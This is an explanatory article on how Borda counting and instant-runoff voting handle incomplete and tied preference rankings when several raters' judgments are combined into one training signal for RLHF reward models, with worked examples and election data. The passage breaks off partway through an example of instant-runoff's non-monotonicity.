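# Instant-runoff and Borda counting for combining partial preference rankings in AI training

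## Ranked feedback and the problem of combining it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments about which of their responses are better. These judgments come from raters, which here include human annotators, reward models (models trained to score responses) and language models acting as judges. When several raters rank the same responses, their rankings usually differ, so a developer who wants one training signal has to choose how to combine them.

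Voting theorists have worked on that problem since the eighteenth century. One of their rules, the Borda count, gives each option points for its position in every ranking and adds up the points. Another, instant-runoff, repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and counts those rankings towards their next choice, until one option has a majority. Instant-runoff beat the Borda count in a study of published forecasts of the basketball draft, but it is unclear whether it would also do so on AI preference data. No known study has trained a reward model on the output of each rule and measured the resulting models, so the case for either rule rests on theory, worked examples and experiments on related problems.

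### How preferences train a model

In the first of RLHF's three steps, developers collect preferences. A model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the best one or ranks them all.

They then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

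P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model, which researchers call the policy, writes new responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats alignment as a voting problem, describes the ideal end point of this step, where the policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β·r). Here r is the response's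 score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A lead of 0.2 points multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 2.7 when β is 5, and by about 55 when β is 20. A mistake in combining the raters' views that looks minor in the reward model may therefore have a large effect on the policy.

Rankings entered this process early because ranking a batch of responses yields comparisons faster than judging pairs one at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that followed instructions better. OpenAI first trained the model directly on good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. For the reward model, labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairs. The reward-model dataset held about 33,000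 training prompts. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues split every ranking into pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together in training. They never counted votes. Different labelers' preferences were combined only in training the reward model, and standard training combines them in a way that resembles Borda counting.

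### Where several rankings of the same responses arise

Combining rankings by vote requires several annotators per prompt, and many preference datasets have only one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists a single annotator per prompt for two well-known earlier datasets, HH and PRISM. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts. Other recent datasets have fewer people judging the same responses. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs of responses, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 had five annotators but at first published only their mean scores, which do not show who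 preferred what. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a later update added the individual annotations.

The closest public match to an election is probably CoVal, a dataset for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and had each of them rank four responses to as many as 20 prompts on contested subjects. For a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef, 14 participants ranked the answers by personal preference. Seven put a balanced overview first, five preferred a defence of personal choice, one chose an answer about culinary heritage, and one tied the overview and the defence of choice for first. No one's first choice was the answer telling people to stop. In a follow-up study with new responses, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, needed a single crowd order for each prompt. They converted each ranking into position numbers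 and averaged them, though another rule might have given a different order.

Machines also produce several rankings of the same responses. A developer with several reward models can sort the responses by each model's scores and get one complete ranking per model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) includes a dataset made this way, using reward models with different objectives so that they would sometimes disagree. Panels of language-model judges are also common. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes panels that compared responses in pairs. *OSCAR* (2026), which reuses the data, reports between 10 and 20 judges in each of four datasets, with 65,208 judgments in all. A panel of 20 judges that share errors provides less information than its size suggests.

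OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the study behind CoVal, compared participants' rankings of four responses with those of a reasoning model that ranked the same responses according to the company's written rules for model behaviour. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracies.

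### Why rankings are partial

Preference data are seldom as complete as textbook elections, in which every voter ranks every candidate. A partial ranking omits some options, and what the omission means depends on how it came about.

A top-truncated ranking lists a rater's best options in order and leaves the rest unranked. Community Alignment consists of the shortest such rankings, in which each annotator saw four responses and named one favourite. This settles three of the six pairwise comparisons, because the favourite ranks above each of the other responses, but the order among those three is unknown. Leaving a response unranked is still informative, because the rater saw it and chose another.

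When raters rank subsets, each rater orders every item shown, but different raters see different items. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected rankings of four items drawn from a list of 50, or five drawn from a list of 36. A ranking of four items orders only six of the 1,225 pairs in a list of 50 and gives no evidence about the other 46 items. A counting rule that treats absence as a low placing would therefore rank an item lower because the rater wasn't shown it.

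In RLHF, evaluators normally rank only a subset of the possible responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each evaluator sees only a small part of an unlimited space of prompts and responses, and that each response reaches only a few evaluators. The smallest subset that can be ranked is a pair, as in a pairwise judgment. In one of the judge-panel datasets that *OSCAR* analyses, the 990 questions each compare one fixed pair of the 45 models, so no single question yields a ranking of three models, however many judges there are.

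Some raters see every response but leave a few of them tied. About 26% of the annotations in the length-filtered MultiPref data are ties. Among the fourteen people who ranked the beef answers, four tied the heritage answer with the one telling people to stop, and three of those four had marked both answers as unacceptable. Their ties are understandable, since choosing between two answers one would reject anyway is tedious and perhaps meaningless. SP-Rank includes a variant in which participants pick their best two or three items without ordering them. This set resembles a top-truncated ranking with a tie at the top, and a rule that needs a single first choice cannot use it without a convention for splitting the tie.

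A count may have to combine rankings of different lengths. One rater might rank four responses in full, another might name only one, and a third might give a preference between two responses that nobody else compared.

### What "better" could mean

Whether one counting rule outperforms another depends on what the count is for. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. In the first, some options are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, and each vote is a noisy estimate of how good the options are, so the count is meant to recover the correct outcome. In the second, voters want different things, and the count is meant to find a good compromise.

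SP-Rank fits the idea of noisy estimates. Its participants ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, so there is a correct order to check a rule's output against. A mathematics prompt with one right answer is similar. The beef question has no correct order for a count to find, and neither does an example from Zhang and colleagues, in which a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, and neither group is mistaken.

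Standard RLHF, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that differences between annotators express human values and should not be treated as errors. Both positions have evidence behind them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it is hard to read the third of answers that changed as settled values. InstructGPT's labelers, on a different task, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so disagreement between two people may partly reflect each person's own inconsistency. But Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found large differences in values within every country, even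 after averaging each person's choices over many prompts, which should remove much of the noise.

Most preference data therefore mix error with real disagreement, in proportions that vary by prompt. A rule that recovers a correct order well may still be poor at finding a compromise. A contest over forecasts, where later events show who was right, can only test how well a rule recovers a correct order.

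It also matters whether a rule returns a winner or a ranking of all the options, a distinction Conitzer and Sandholm make. One procedure can often do both. Borda totals rank all the options at once, while instant-runoff is designed to find a winner and needs a further convention to rank the rest.

Whether a developer needs only a winner or a full ranking depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, uses only the winner. A reward model can learn more from a full ranking, because ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, compared with three from the winner alone. Even a full ranking is only an intermediate step, since a reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen, as Dai and Fleisig stress.

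### An example with thirteen raters

Suppose thirteen raters rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt.

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

One way to read such a table is to compare the responses two at a time and see which one more raters prefer, known as the pairwise majority. C beats A by 7 to 6, because the four raters in the second row and the three in the third all prefer it. The same seven raters prefer B to A, and C beats B by 9 to 4. Pairwise majorities thus give the order C, B, A. C is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a direct comparison.

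The example is deliberately difficult. A has the most first places, six, but everyone else ranks it last. C has the fewest, three, but no rater ranks it last. Two of the three majorities also depend on a single rater. If the raters are noisy judges of a single truth, the right answer depends on the kind of mistakes they make. If they want different things, it depends on how much weight a compromise should give to being someone's favourite versus being acceptable to all.

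Suppose the six raters in the first row name only A, while the other seven rank as before. The six have seen all three responses, so A still ranks above B and C for them, and the two 7-to-6 results are unchanged. But those six had supplied most of the support for C over B. Now only the other seven compare the two, and B wins by 4 to 3. B replaces C as the Condorcet winner, although no rater's opinion has changed.

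## How Borda counting treats incomplete rankings

With m options, the Borda count gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for last place. The options are then ranked by total points. Hitzig and colleagues averaged the responses' positions for CoVal, which gives the same order as the Borda count if every rater ranks every response, because a response's average position is then m minus its average points.

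In the thirteen-rater example, a first place is worth two points and a second place is worth one. C gets two points from each of three raters and one point from each of the other ten, for a total of 16. A has 12 points, all from the six raters who put it first. B has 11, with eight from first places and three from second places. C wins, followed by A and then B.

Each of these points also stands for a comparison won. A response in first place ranks above two others and gets two points, and one in second place ranks above one other and gets one. If N(x, y) is the number of raters who place x above y, the Borda total of x is therefore

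B(x) = sum of N(x, y) over every other option y.

Seven raters rank C above A and nine rank C above B, so C's total is again 16. A's total is 6 + 6 = 12, and B's is 7 + 4 = 11.

This form of the count explains why an option that loses to every other by pairwise majority cannot come first, which is one of Borda counting's strengths. The average option wins half of its comparisons, and such an option wins fewer than half, so its total is below average. A Condorcet winner's total is above average, so it cannot come last, though it can fail to win.

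Borda counting can rank the options below the winner in an order that contradicts the majority. Seven of the thirteen raters prefer B to A, yet A finishes a point ahead of B. All six raters who prefer A place C between A and B, which puts A two points ahead on each of their rankings. Of the seven who prefer B, four place C between B and A, but the other three place B directly above A, which puts B only one point ahead. A therefore gains 12 points on B from the first group and loses 11 from the second. If C were not on the list, B would beat A by 7 to 6.

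The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition that forbids this, under which the order of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because it stops a rule from taking account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. On this view, a rater who places C between A and B has expressed a stronger preference than one who ranks A and B next to each other. This defence is reasonable when the options in between are spread evenly over the range of quality. In preference data, however, those options are whatever responses the model happened to write, and two near-copies ranked between A and B would widen the gap in their scores even if no rater's preference were stronger.

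### What an unlisted option is worth

The definition of Borda counting assumes complete rankings. When six of the thirteen raters name only A, they give it two points each, but the count needs a convention for how many points B and C get.

One convention gives unlisted options no points. Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect...*, reports that Slovenia and Kiribati count political elections this way. Another convention shares the leftover points equally. If a rater ranks only A out of three options, the remaining places are worth one point and zero, so B and C get half a point each. The modified Borda count bases points on the length of the list. A ranking of r options gives r points to the first, one fewer to each option after it, down to one for the last, and none to unlisted options. A rater who names only A therefore gives it one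 point, while a rater who ranks all three options gives them three, two and one.

| Rankings and convention | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | 12 | 11 | 16 | C |
| Truncated, nothing for unlisted options | 12 | 11 | 10 | A |
| Truncated, leftover points shared | 12 | 14 | 13 | B |
| Truncated, modified count | 13 | 18 | 17 | B |

The last three rows use identical rankings, so only the convention for missing entries decides whether A or B wins. None of the three conventions recovers C, which lost its majority over B when the rankings were truncated.

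Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, trace such differences to the treatment of ties. The six short lists leave B and C tied. If a tie counts as a win for neither option, the unlisted options get nothing. If it counts as half a win for each, B and C gain three points apiece, as they do when the leftover points are shared. If it counts as a full win for each, they gain six apiece, and the totals are 12 for A, 17 for B and 16 for C. Each total is one point below its modified Borda total, and counting ties as full wins always produces the same order as the modified count. Some authors instead use "modified Borda count" for the convention that gives unlisted options nothing.

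Giving unlisted options no points treats each of them as if the rater had put it last. Sharing the remaining points among them treats the rater as thinking less of them than of the listed options but having no opinion about their order. The modified count gives short rankings less weight. A rater who names one of three responses puts it one point ahead of the others, whereas a complete ranking puts its first choice two points ahead of its last.

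Terzopoulou and Endriss also identify a property unique to each convention among Borda-style counts. Giving unlisted options nothing is the only convention under which an option at the bottom of a ranking gets the same score however many others are tied with it. Sharing points among unlisted options is the only one that guarantees a tie among all options whenever raters divide evenly on every pair. The modified count is the only one under which adding an option to the end of a list never changes the point gaps among the listed options, including the new one.

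The evenly divided case is a good argument for sharing the leftover points, and so is the thirteen-rater example. In the truncated version, A still loses to both B and C by 7 to 6, yet it wins when unlisted options get no points. Terzopoulou and Endriss give a similar case with nine raters and four options. Four raters name only one option, and the other five all rank it last. That option loses every comparison by 5 to 4 but wins the count with 12 points, against 10 for each rival. An option that loses every comparison cannot win when the unlisted options share the leftover points equally, because each tie adds half a win to each side and the earlier argument about averages still applies.

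Under the modified Borda count, an option can win even if it loses to every rival head-to-head. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, construct an example with fourteen voters. Four rank A first and divide evenly on the order of B and C, five list only B, and five list only C. A loses to each rival by 5 to 4, since voters who list neither of two options express no preference between them. But A gets 12 points from its four complete rankings, while B and C get 11 each. Giving complete rankings more weight might make sense if the voters who submitted them had worked more carefully, but not if they simply had more time or an interface that asked for more.

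Some methods avoid the question by discarding incomplete rankings. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), a study in which language models rank one another's answers, compares several ways of combining the rankings, one of which drops any evaluator with a missing rank. In the thirteen-rater example, that method would remove all six of A's supporters. B would win with 11 points, C would have 10, and A would have none.

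If every rater names exactly one option, as in Community Alignment, all three conventions rank the options by their number of first places. For longer lists of equal length, Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, found that sharing the points and giving nothing produced very similar results. They also compared rules by how high the winner's Borda total would have been on the complete rankings. They proved that when all lists are the same length, no rule that sees only the shortened lists has a better worst-case guarantee than giving nothing. This guarantee does not extend to lists of different lengths, where the choice of convention matters most.

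### Responses a rater never saw

All these conventions place unlisted options below listed ones, which is wrong when the rater never saw them.

When SP-Rank's participants ranked four items out of 50, the ordinary scale would have given those four 49, 48, 47 and 46 points. Splitting the remaining points equally would give each unseen item 22.5, so even the item a participant ranked last of the four would score far higher than items the participant never judged.

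Assigning points by position within each short list can also distort the combined ranking. *Stochastic Rank Aggregation* (2013) gives an example with three two-item lists: a above b, b above c, and c above d. With two points for first place and one for second, b and c get three points each, a gets two and d gets one. Nothing is ranked above a in any list, but a comes third because it appears in only one.

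*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a better treatment for benchmarks where some language systems have no score on some tasks. For each partial ranking, the method averages the Borda points over all the complete rankings that agree with it. A missing system could be anywhere in the order, so it gets the middle score, (m − 1)/2.

The points for the options in the list follow from the number of places a missing option could take. A list of s options has s + 1 gaps, counting those above the first and below the last, and a missing option is equally likely to fall into any of them. On average, the option in place j therefore gets

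(m + 1)(s + 1 − j)/(s + 1) − 1 points.

For four items out of 50, this gives 39.8, 29.6, 19.4 and 9.2 points, with 24.5 for every unseen item. An item ranked last of four now gets fewer points than an unseen item. In the example with three short lists, a comes first, b and c tie, and d comes last.

The same principle covers top-truncated rankings. If a rater saw every option, the complete rankings that agree with the list all place the unlisted options at the bottom, and averaging over these rankings gives each unlisted option an equal share of the leftover points. A developer can therefore treat both kinds of gap consistently only if the dataset records which responses each rater saw. With pairwise judgments alone, each win adds a fixed amount to an option's score and each loss subtracts the same amount, so the count orders options by wins minus losses. An option then gains no automatic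 advantage from being compared more often, but it still gains one from facing mostly weak rivals.

Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores from real benchmarks and comparing the resulting order with the one from the full data. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, its rank correlation with the full order was more than 10 points higher than that of the usual method, which averages the remaining scores. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem* (2025) also reports that Borda performs well with missing data. It did better than a more specialised method when 30% of positions were missing, and by a larger margin at 60%. Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majorities they win, performed similarly well. Neither result shows that Borda handles missing data better than instant-runoff.

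### Scales that favour first places

Borda counting uses equal steps between ranks, but other scales are possible. One counts only first places, and top-weighted scales fall between that and Borda. The Pacific island state of Nauru elects its parliament on a reciprocal scale, with one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The gap between first and second place is therefore three times the gap between second and third.

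In the thirteen-rater example with complete rankings, the reciprocal scale gives A 8.33 points, C 8 and B 7.5, so A wins even though seven raters rank it last. If a first place is worth one point, a second place λ and a last place zero, A has 6 points, B has 4 + 3λ and C has 3 + 10λ. A wins if λ is below 0.3, and C wins if it is above. Borda counting sets λ at 0.5, so C wins. Subtracting a third of a point from every place on the reciprocal scale, then rescaling so that a first place is worth one point, gives a λ of 0.25, so A wins.

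The reciprocal scale is less sensitive to truncation. If the six raters name only A, A wins whether the unlisted options get nothing or share the leftover points. Ayadi and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations. They drew rankings from the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses from a reference order. In noisy elections with 100 voters and seven options, they kept only each voter's top two. The Borda count on these short lists chose the same winner as on the complete rankings in 77% of elections, compared with 90% for the reciprocal scale. When they drew samples of 50 ballots from a 2002 Dublin election with twelve candidates and kept the top three places, the figures were about 75% and 92%.

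These figures measure how often a rule gives the same result before and after truncation, so rules that make little use of the lower places tend to score well. A rule that counted only first places would score 100%, even if it chose poorly. Stability is useful if the developer already wants first places to dominate, but it isn't a reason to prefer such a rule.

With enough data, the choice of scale may not matter. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies rankings of small subsets, where every subset of a given size is equally likely to be observed. One result assumes that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by filling each place in turn, with better options more likely to come next. Under these assumptions, expected scores put the options in the correct order on both Borda's scale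 and the reciprocal one. The choice of scale therefore matters when data are scarce, when some subsets appear more often than others, or when raters depart from the model, and preference data usually meet at least one of these conditions.

### Borda counts in 421 elections

Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2023, using five versions of the Borda count. Three were the conventions described above. The other two used top-weighted scales and shared the leftover points. With six candidates, the quadratic scale gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the exponential scale gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

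| Failure | Nothing for unlisted | Points shared | Modified | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate with most first places, and over half of them, loses | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| A Condorcet winner loses | 4.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Removing losing candidates changes the winner | 3.3% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

The first row covers the 228 elections in which a candidate had a majority of first places, the second row covers the 419 with a Condorcet winner, and the third row covers the 396 with ten or fewer candidates. All five versions chose the same winner in 384 of the 421 elections (91%), and the three versions that share leftover points agreed in nearly 96%. Deliberately leaving candidates off a ballot could have changed the result in 46.6% of elections when unlisted candidates got nothing, in 22.3% when ballots shared the points on Borda's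 scale, and in none under the modified count.

The one majority failure under sharing came from a 2022 election for Alaska's state legislature. Sarah Vance received about 52% of first-place votes, but most supporters of the other two candidates ranked her last or not at all, and Louis Flora won the Borda count by 92.5 points. Some would call this result a failure, and others would call it a good compromise.

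The Borda result for a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, is harder to defend. Of the two candidates, Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358. Fox and Bruyns gave two points for first place, one for second and none to an unlisted candidate. Thomas won by 30,286 points to 30,226 because more of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the rival's name off. This result depends on giving last place one point. If last place is worth zero, as in the definition above, leaving out the second of two names changes nothing and Aguilar wins. Adding a point to every place doesn't affect the winner when rankings are complete, but it can when unlisted options get nothing.

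Fox and Bruyns compare their rates with those from an earlier study of instant-runoff elections in the United States, in which a Condorcet winner lost in 1.1% of cases and removing losing candidates changed the winner in 1.6%. Both rates are lower than those of any Borda version. The comparison is limited because the two studies used different elections, voters in the recounted elections filled in their ballots for an instant-runoff count, and there is no correct winner to check against. Still, the figures suggest that instant-runoff agrees with pairwise majorities at least as often as Borda does when thousands of people vote, though a panel of five or ten raters may behave differently.

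Borda's clearest advantage in the comparison is monotonicity. Moving an option up in a ranking, while leaving the others in the same order, cannot hurt it, because its own points stay the same or rise and no rival gains more points than it does. This holds for all five versions. In training, a rater who comes to think better of a response can therefore never make it lose by moving it up. In the earlier study, 1.6% of the instant-runoff elections had a winner who could have lost by moving up on some ballots.

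## How instant-runoff counting treats incomplete rankings

Instant-runoff gives each ranking one vote at a time, for the highest option on it that is still in the count. It therefore needs no points scale and no convention for what an unlisted option is worth. The count repeats four steps:

1. Count the votes for each remaining option.
2. If one option has more than half of these votes, declare it the winner.
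3. Otherwise, remove the option with the fewest votes and pass each of its rankings to the next remaining option on the list.
4. Set aside any ranking that has no options left, then return to step 1.

The rankings set aside in step 4 are exhausted and no longer count towards the total in step 2. The winner therefore needs a majority of the active rankings, not of all the rankings submitted. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, instead remove options until only one is left, and point out that stopping once an option has a majority gives the same winner. No rival can overtake an option with more than half of the active rankings, because that option keeps them all while its rivals share the rest.

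Requiring a majority of all rankings could leave no winner. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 480 ballots in which B beats A by 240 to 230 after ten ballots have no remaining candidates ranked. B has a majority of the 470 active ballots but exactly half of all 480. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) describes a real case with three main candidates. Nick Begich had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated first, and 11,290 of his supporters had ranked nobody else. Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. Peltola's votes were 51.5% of the active ballots but 48.4% of all ballots cast.

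Setting an exhausted ranking aside has the same effect as treating its unlisted options as tied, because giving each remaining option one vote would not change the gaps between their vote totals.

### Ties

Some raters tie options at the top of their rankings, as in one variant of SP-Rank. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, compare giving each tied option a full vote with splitting one vote equally among them. In one of their examples, 19 of 37 voters put option a first, tied with b, c or both. Splitting the votes eliminates a immediately and elects d, which none of those 19 put first, while full votes elect a. Delemazure and Peters favour full votes, and the example is a good argument for that choice, since splitting weakens an option whenever its supporters tie it with another. With full votes, several options can have a majority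 at the same time, so the count has to continue until one is left.

Two options can also tie for the fewest votes. This is rare among thousands of voters but common on a small panel, and how the tie is broken can decide the winner. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) gives an example with seven rankings: three of A, B, C; two of B, C, A; and two of C, B, A. B and C have two first places each. If the count removes C, B beats A by 4 to 3. If it removes B, C beats A by the same margin. A coin toss could therefore elect C, although five of the seven raters prefer B to C.

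*Improving the Aggregation and Evaluation of NBA Mock Drafts* (Fisher and Montague, 2023) breaks such ties by average position. In the seven-rater example, this would eliminate C, which has the worse average. Another approach tries every way of breaking the ties and reports all the options that could win. This can take too long in a large election, but Boehmer and colleagues show that it is manageable with few raters. There can be no more options with a first place than there are raters, and the other options drop out immediately without changing the count.

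### Truncation in the thirteen-rater example

In the thirteen-rater example, A has six first places, B has four and C has three. None has the seven needed for a majority, so the instant-runoff count removes C. The three raters who rank C first all rank B second, so their votes move to B, which beats A by 7 to 6. The Borda count picks C on the same rankings.

If the six raters who prefer A rank only A, B still wins the instant-runoff count by 7 to 6, although the same truncation changed the Borda winner. Instant-runoff counting uses a lower place on a ranking only after it has removed every option above it. It never removes A before the final comparison, so those raters' second and third choices would not have affected the result.

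The feature that makes the result stable also eliminates C. All ten raters who do not put C first put it second, but the count never uses those second places because A and B are still in the count when C is eliminated. The only second places it uses are the three for B. C is therefore eliminated first, although it beats both other responses head to head.

The result is much less stable if other raters shorten their rankings.

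| Raters who name only their first choice | Final comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | B 7, A 6 | B |
| The six who prefer A | B 7, A 6 | B |
| The four who prefer B | B 7, A 6 | B |
| The three who prefer C | A 6, B 4 | A |
| All thirteen | A 6, B 4 | A |

If C's three supporters name only C, their rankings run out when C is eliminated, and A wins with six of the ten active rankings even though those three raters like A least. Truncating a ranking can therefore change the result only if its first choice is eliminated before the end of the count.

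Instant-runoff also has no good way to handle responses that a rater never saw. The three short lists in the previous section rank a above b, b above c, and c above d, respectively. Instant-runoff eliminates d, which has no first places, leaving a, b and c with one vote each. If the tie-break removes a, b wins by two votes to one, and if it removes b, c wins by the same margin. a can win only if the tie-break removes c and a then wins another tie-break against b. The Borda method that averages over possible complete rankings puts a first without any tie-break. Instant-runoff also counts being first of two as much as being first of fifty, and an option shown to more raters has more chances to come first. Where raters give only pairwise judgments, the data cannot determine an instant-runoff winner.

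### How the permitted length changes the winner

Tomlinson and colleagues studied what happens when every voter's ranking is cut to the same maximum length. They proved that with k options, up to k − 1 different options can win as that length varies, even though nobody's preferences change. The thirteen-rater example has two possible winners, the most that three options allow. A wins if raters may rank only one response, and B wins if they may rank more.

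Their example with four options needs 24 voters:

| Number of voters | Full ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A |
| 2 | A, D, C |
| 6 | B |
| 6 | C |
| 3 | D, B |
| 2 | D, C |

If voters may name only one option, A wins with seven first places. If they may name two, D is eliminated first with five votes. Three of those pass to B and two to C, giving B nine and C eight, so A is eliminated next with seven. The two rankings that list D after A name no remaining option, and B beats C by 9 to 8. If voters may name three, those two rankings pass to C instead, and C wins by 10 to 9. With carefully chosen rankings, the winner can switch back and forth as voters are allowed to name more options.

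Tomlinson and colleagues also shortened the ballots of 168 real elections, with between three and 29 candidates, to see how often this happens outside contrived examples. The winner depended on ballot length in 42 elections, a quarter of the total. Two different candidates won at different lengths in 41 of these, and three did in the other. The share was 14% where the original ballots had room for at most five names and 35% where they had room for more. Some of these changes appear only when voters may name a single candidate, which turns instant-runoff into a count of first places. The test also assumes that voters with less space would give the same ranking but stop sooner.

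In simulations with 1,000 voters and every ranking equally likely, counting only each voter's top three choices produced the same winner as counting full rankings less than half the time when there were 12 or more options. Real raters agree with each other far more than these simulated voters did, so the match rate is probably higher for real preference data.

Instant-runoff is therefore robust to truncation when the missing places are below an option that stays in the count, but it is often sensitive to a low cap on how many options every voter can rank. Fox and Bruyns report that leaving candidates off a ballot could change the result more often under Borda variants than under instant-runoff, but they studied some voters choosing to shorten their ballots, not a cap on all voters. Tomlinson and colleagues did not run the Borda count on their 168 elections, so their results do not show which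 rule is more stable under such a cap.

If each annotator names only one favourite, no ranking can pass to a second choice, so instant-runoff orders the responses by how many annotators chose each one, as the Borda count does.

### Two ways to rank all the options

An instant-runoff count stops once it has a winner, but training on every pair requires a full order. There are two common ways to extend the count to produce one.

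Elimination order uses a single count and ranks the options in reverse order of elimination. In the thirteen-rater example, C is eliminated first and A second, which gives B, A, C. Repeated runoff finds the winner, deletes it from every ranking, restores the eliminated options and counts again to find second place. With B deleted, its four supporters count for C, which beats A by 7 to 6, so the order is B, C, A. Neither order changes if A's six supporters rank only A.

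The two orders would train a reward model in opposite directions on A and C. Repeated runoff is better supported on this pair, since seven raters prefer C to A, but neither order represents the panel well. Thirteen raters comparing three responses make 39 pairwise judgments. The repeated-runoff order matches 18 of them, the elimination order 17, and the Borda order 22. Both runoff orders place B above C, although only four raters prefer B to C.

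With three options and no ties, elimination order puts a Condorcet winner either first or last, because it would win any final comparison and so can lose only by being eliminated in the first round. Repeated runoff puts it no lower than second, because it beats the remaining rival once the winner is removed. In the Alaska election, Begich beat both rivals in direct comparisons, including Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Elimination order would still put him last, behind Palin, while repeated runoff would put him second. If a panel of raters divided in the same way, a reward model trained on elimination order would learn that the most widely acceptable response was the worst.

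Elimination order also works poorly when raters agree. If all thirteen raters rank four responses A, B, C, D, then B, C and D have no first places, and the tie-break decides their order. Repeated runoff recovers A, B, C, D. Boehmer and colleagues found the same problem in simulated elections with 100 voters and ten options. When rankings differed from a common reference order on an average of 15% of pairs or fewer, more than half of the elimination rounds ended in a tie, and random tie-breaks determined much of the final order. Elimination order often matched the top of the Kemeny ranking, the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments, but did worse at the bottom.

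Repeatedly picking the option with the most first places, deleting it and recounting gave better results overall. In the same elections, where voters largely agreed, this method produced no ties and stayed very close to the Kemeny ranking. It differs from repeated runoff because it chooses each winner without eliminations or transfers. But both methods delete winners, which brings lower places into the count, so repeated runoff should share much of this advantage.

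Incomplete rankings cause a different problem for repeated runoff, because lists can run out before every place is filled. Fisher and Montague illustrate the method by combining five lists of the five greatest basketball players, which name eight players in total. After five places are filled, two lists are exhausted, meaning that all their players have been placed. Magic Johnson takes sixth place with two of the three active lists. The written algorithm requires more than half of all the authors, which would leave sixth place unfilled, so the worked example must use a majority of active lists.

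The last two places follow the only list left, the one that began with Horry. A list loses a name each time one of its players wins, so the lists closest to the consensus run out of names first and the most unusual one lasts longest. The bottom of a repeated-runoff order may therefore reflect the opinion of a single eccentric rater when the preference data is top-truncated. A developer could leave those places tied, or train only on the places that a reasonable number of active rankings decided.

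### How moving up can make an option lose

Under instant-runoff, unlike the Borda count, ranking a response higher can make it lose. For example, if seventeen raters rank three responses, response A could win at first but lose after two of the raters move it higher.

| Number of raters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |
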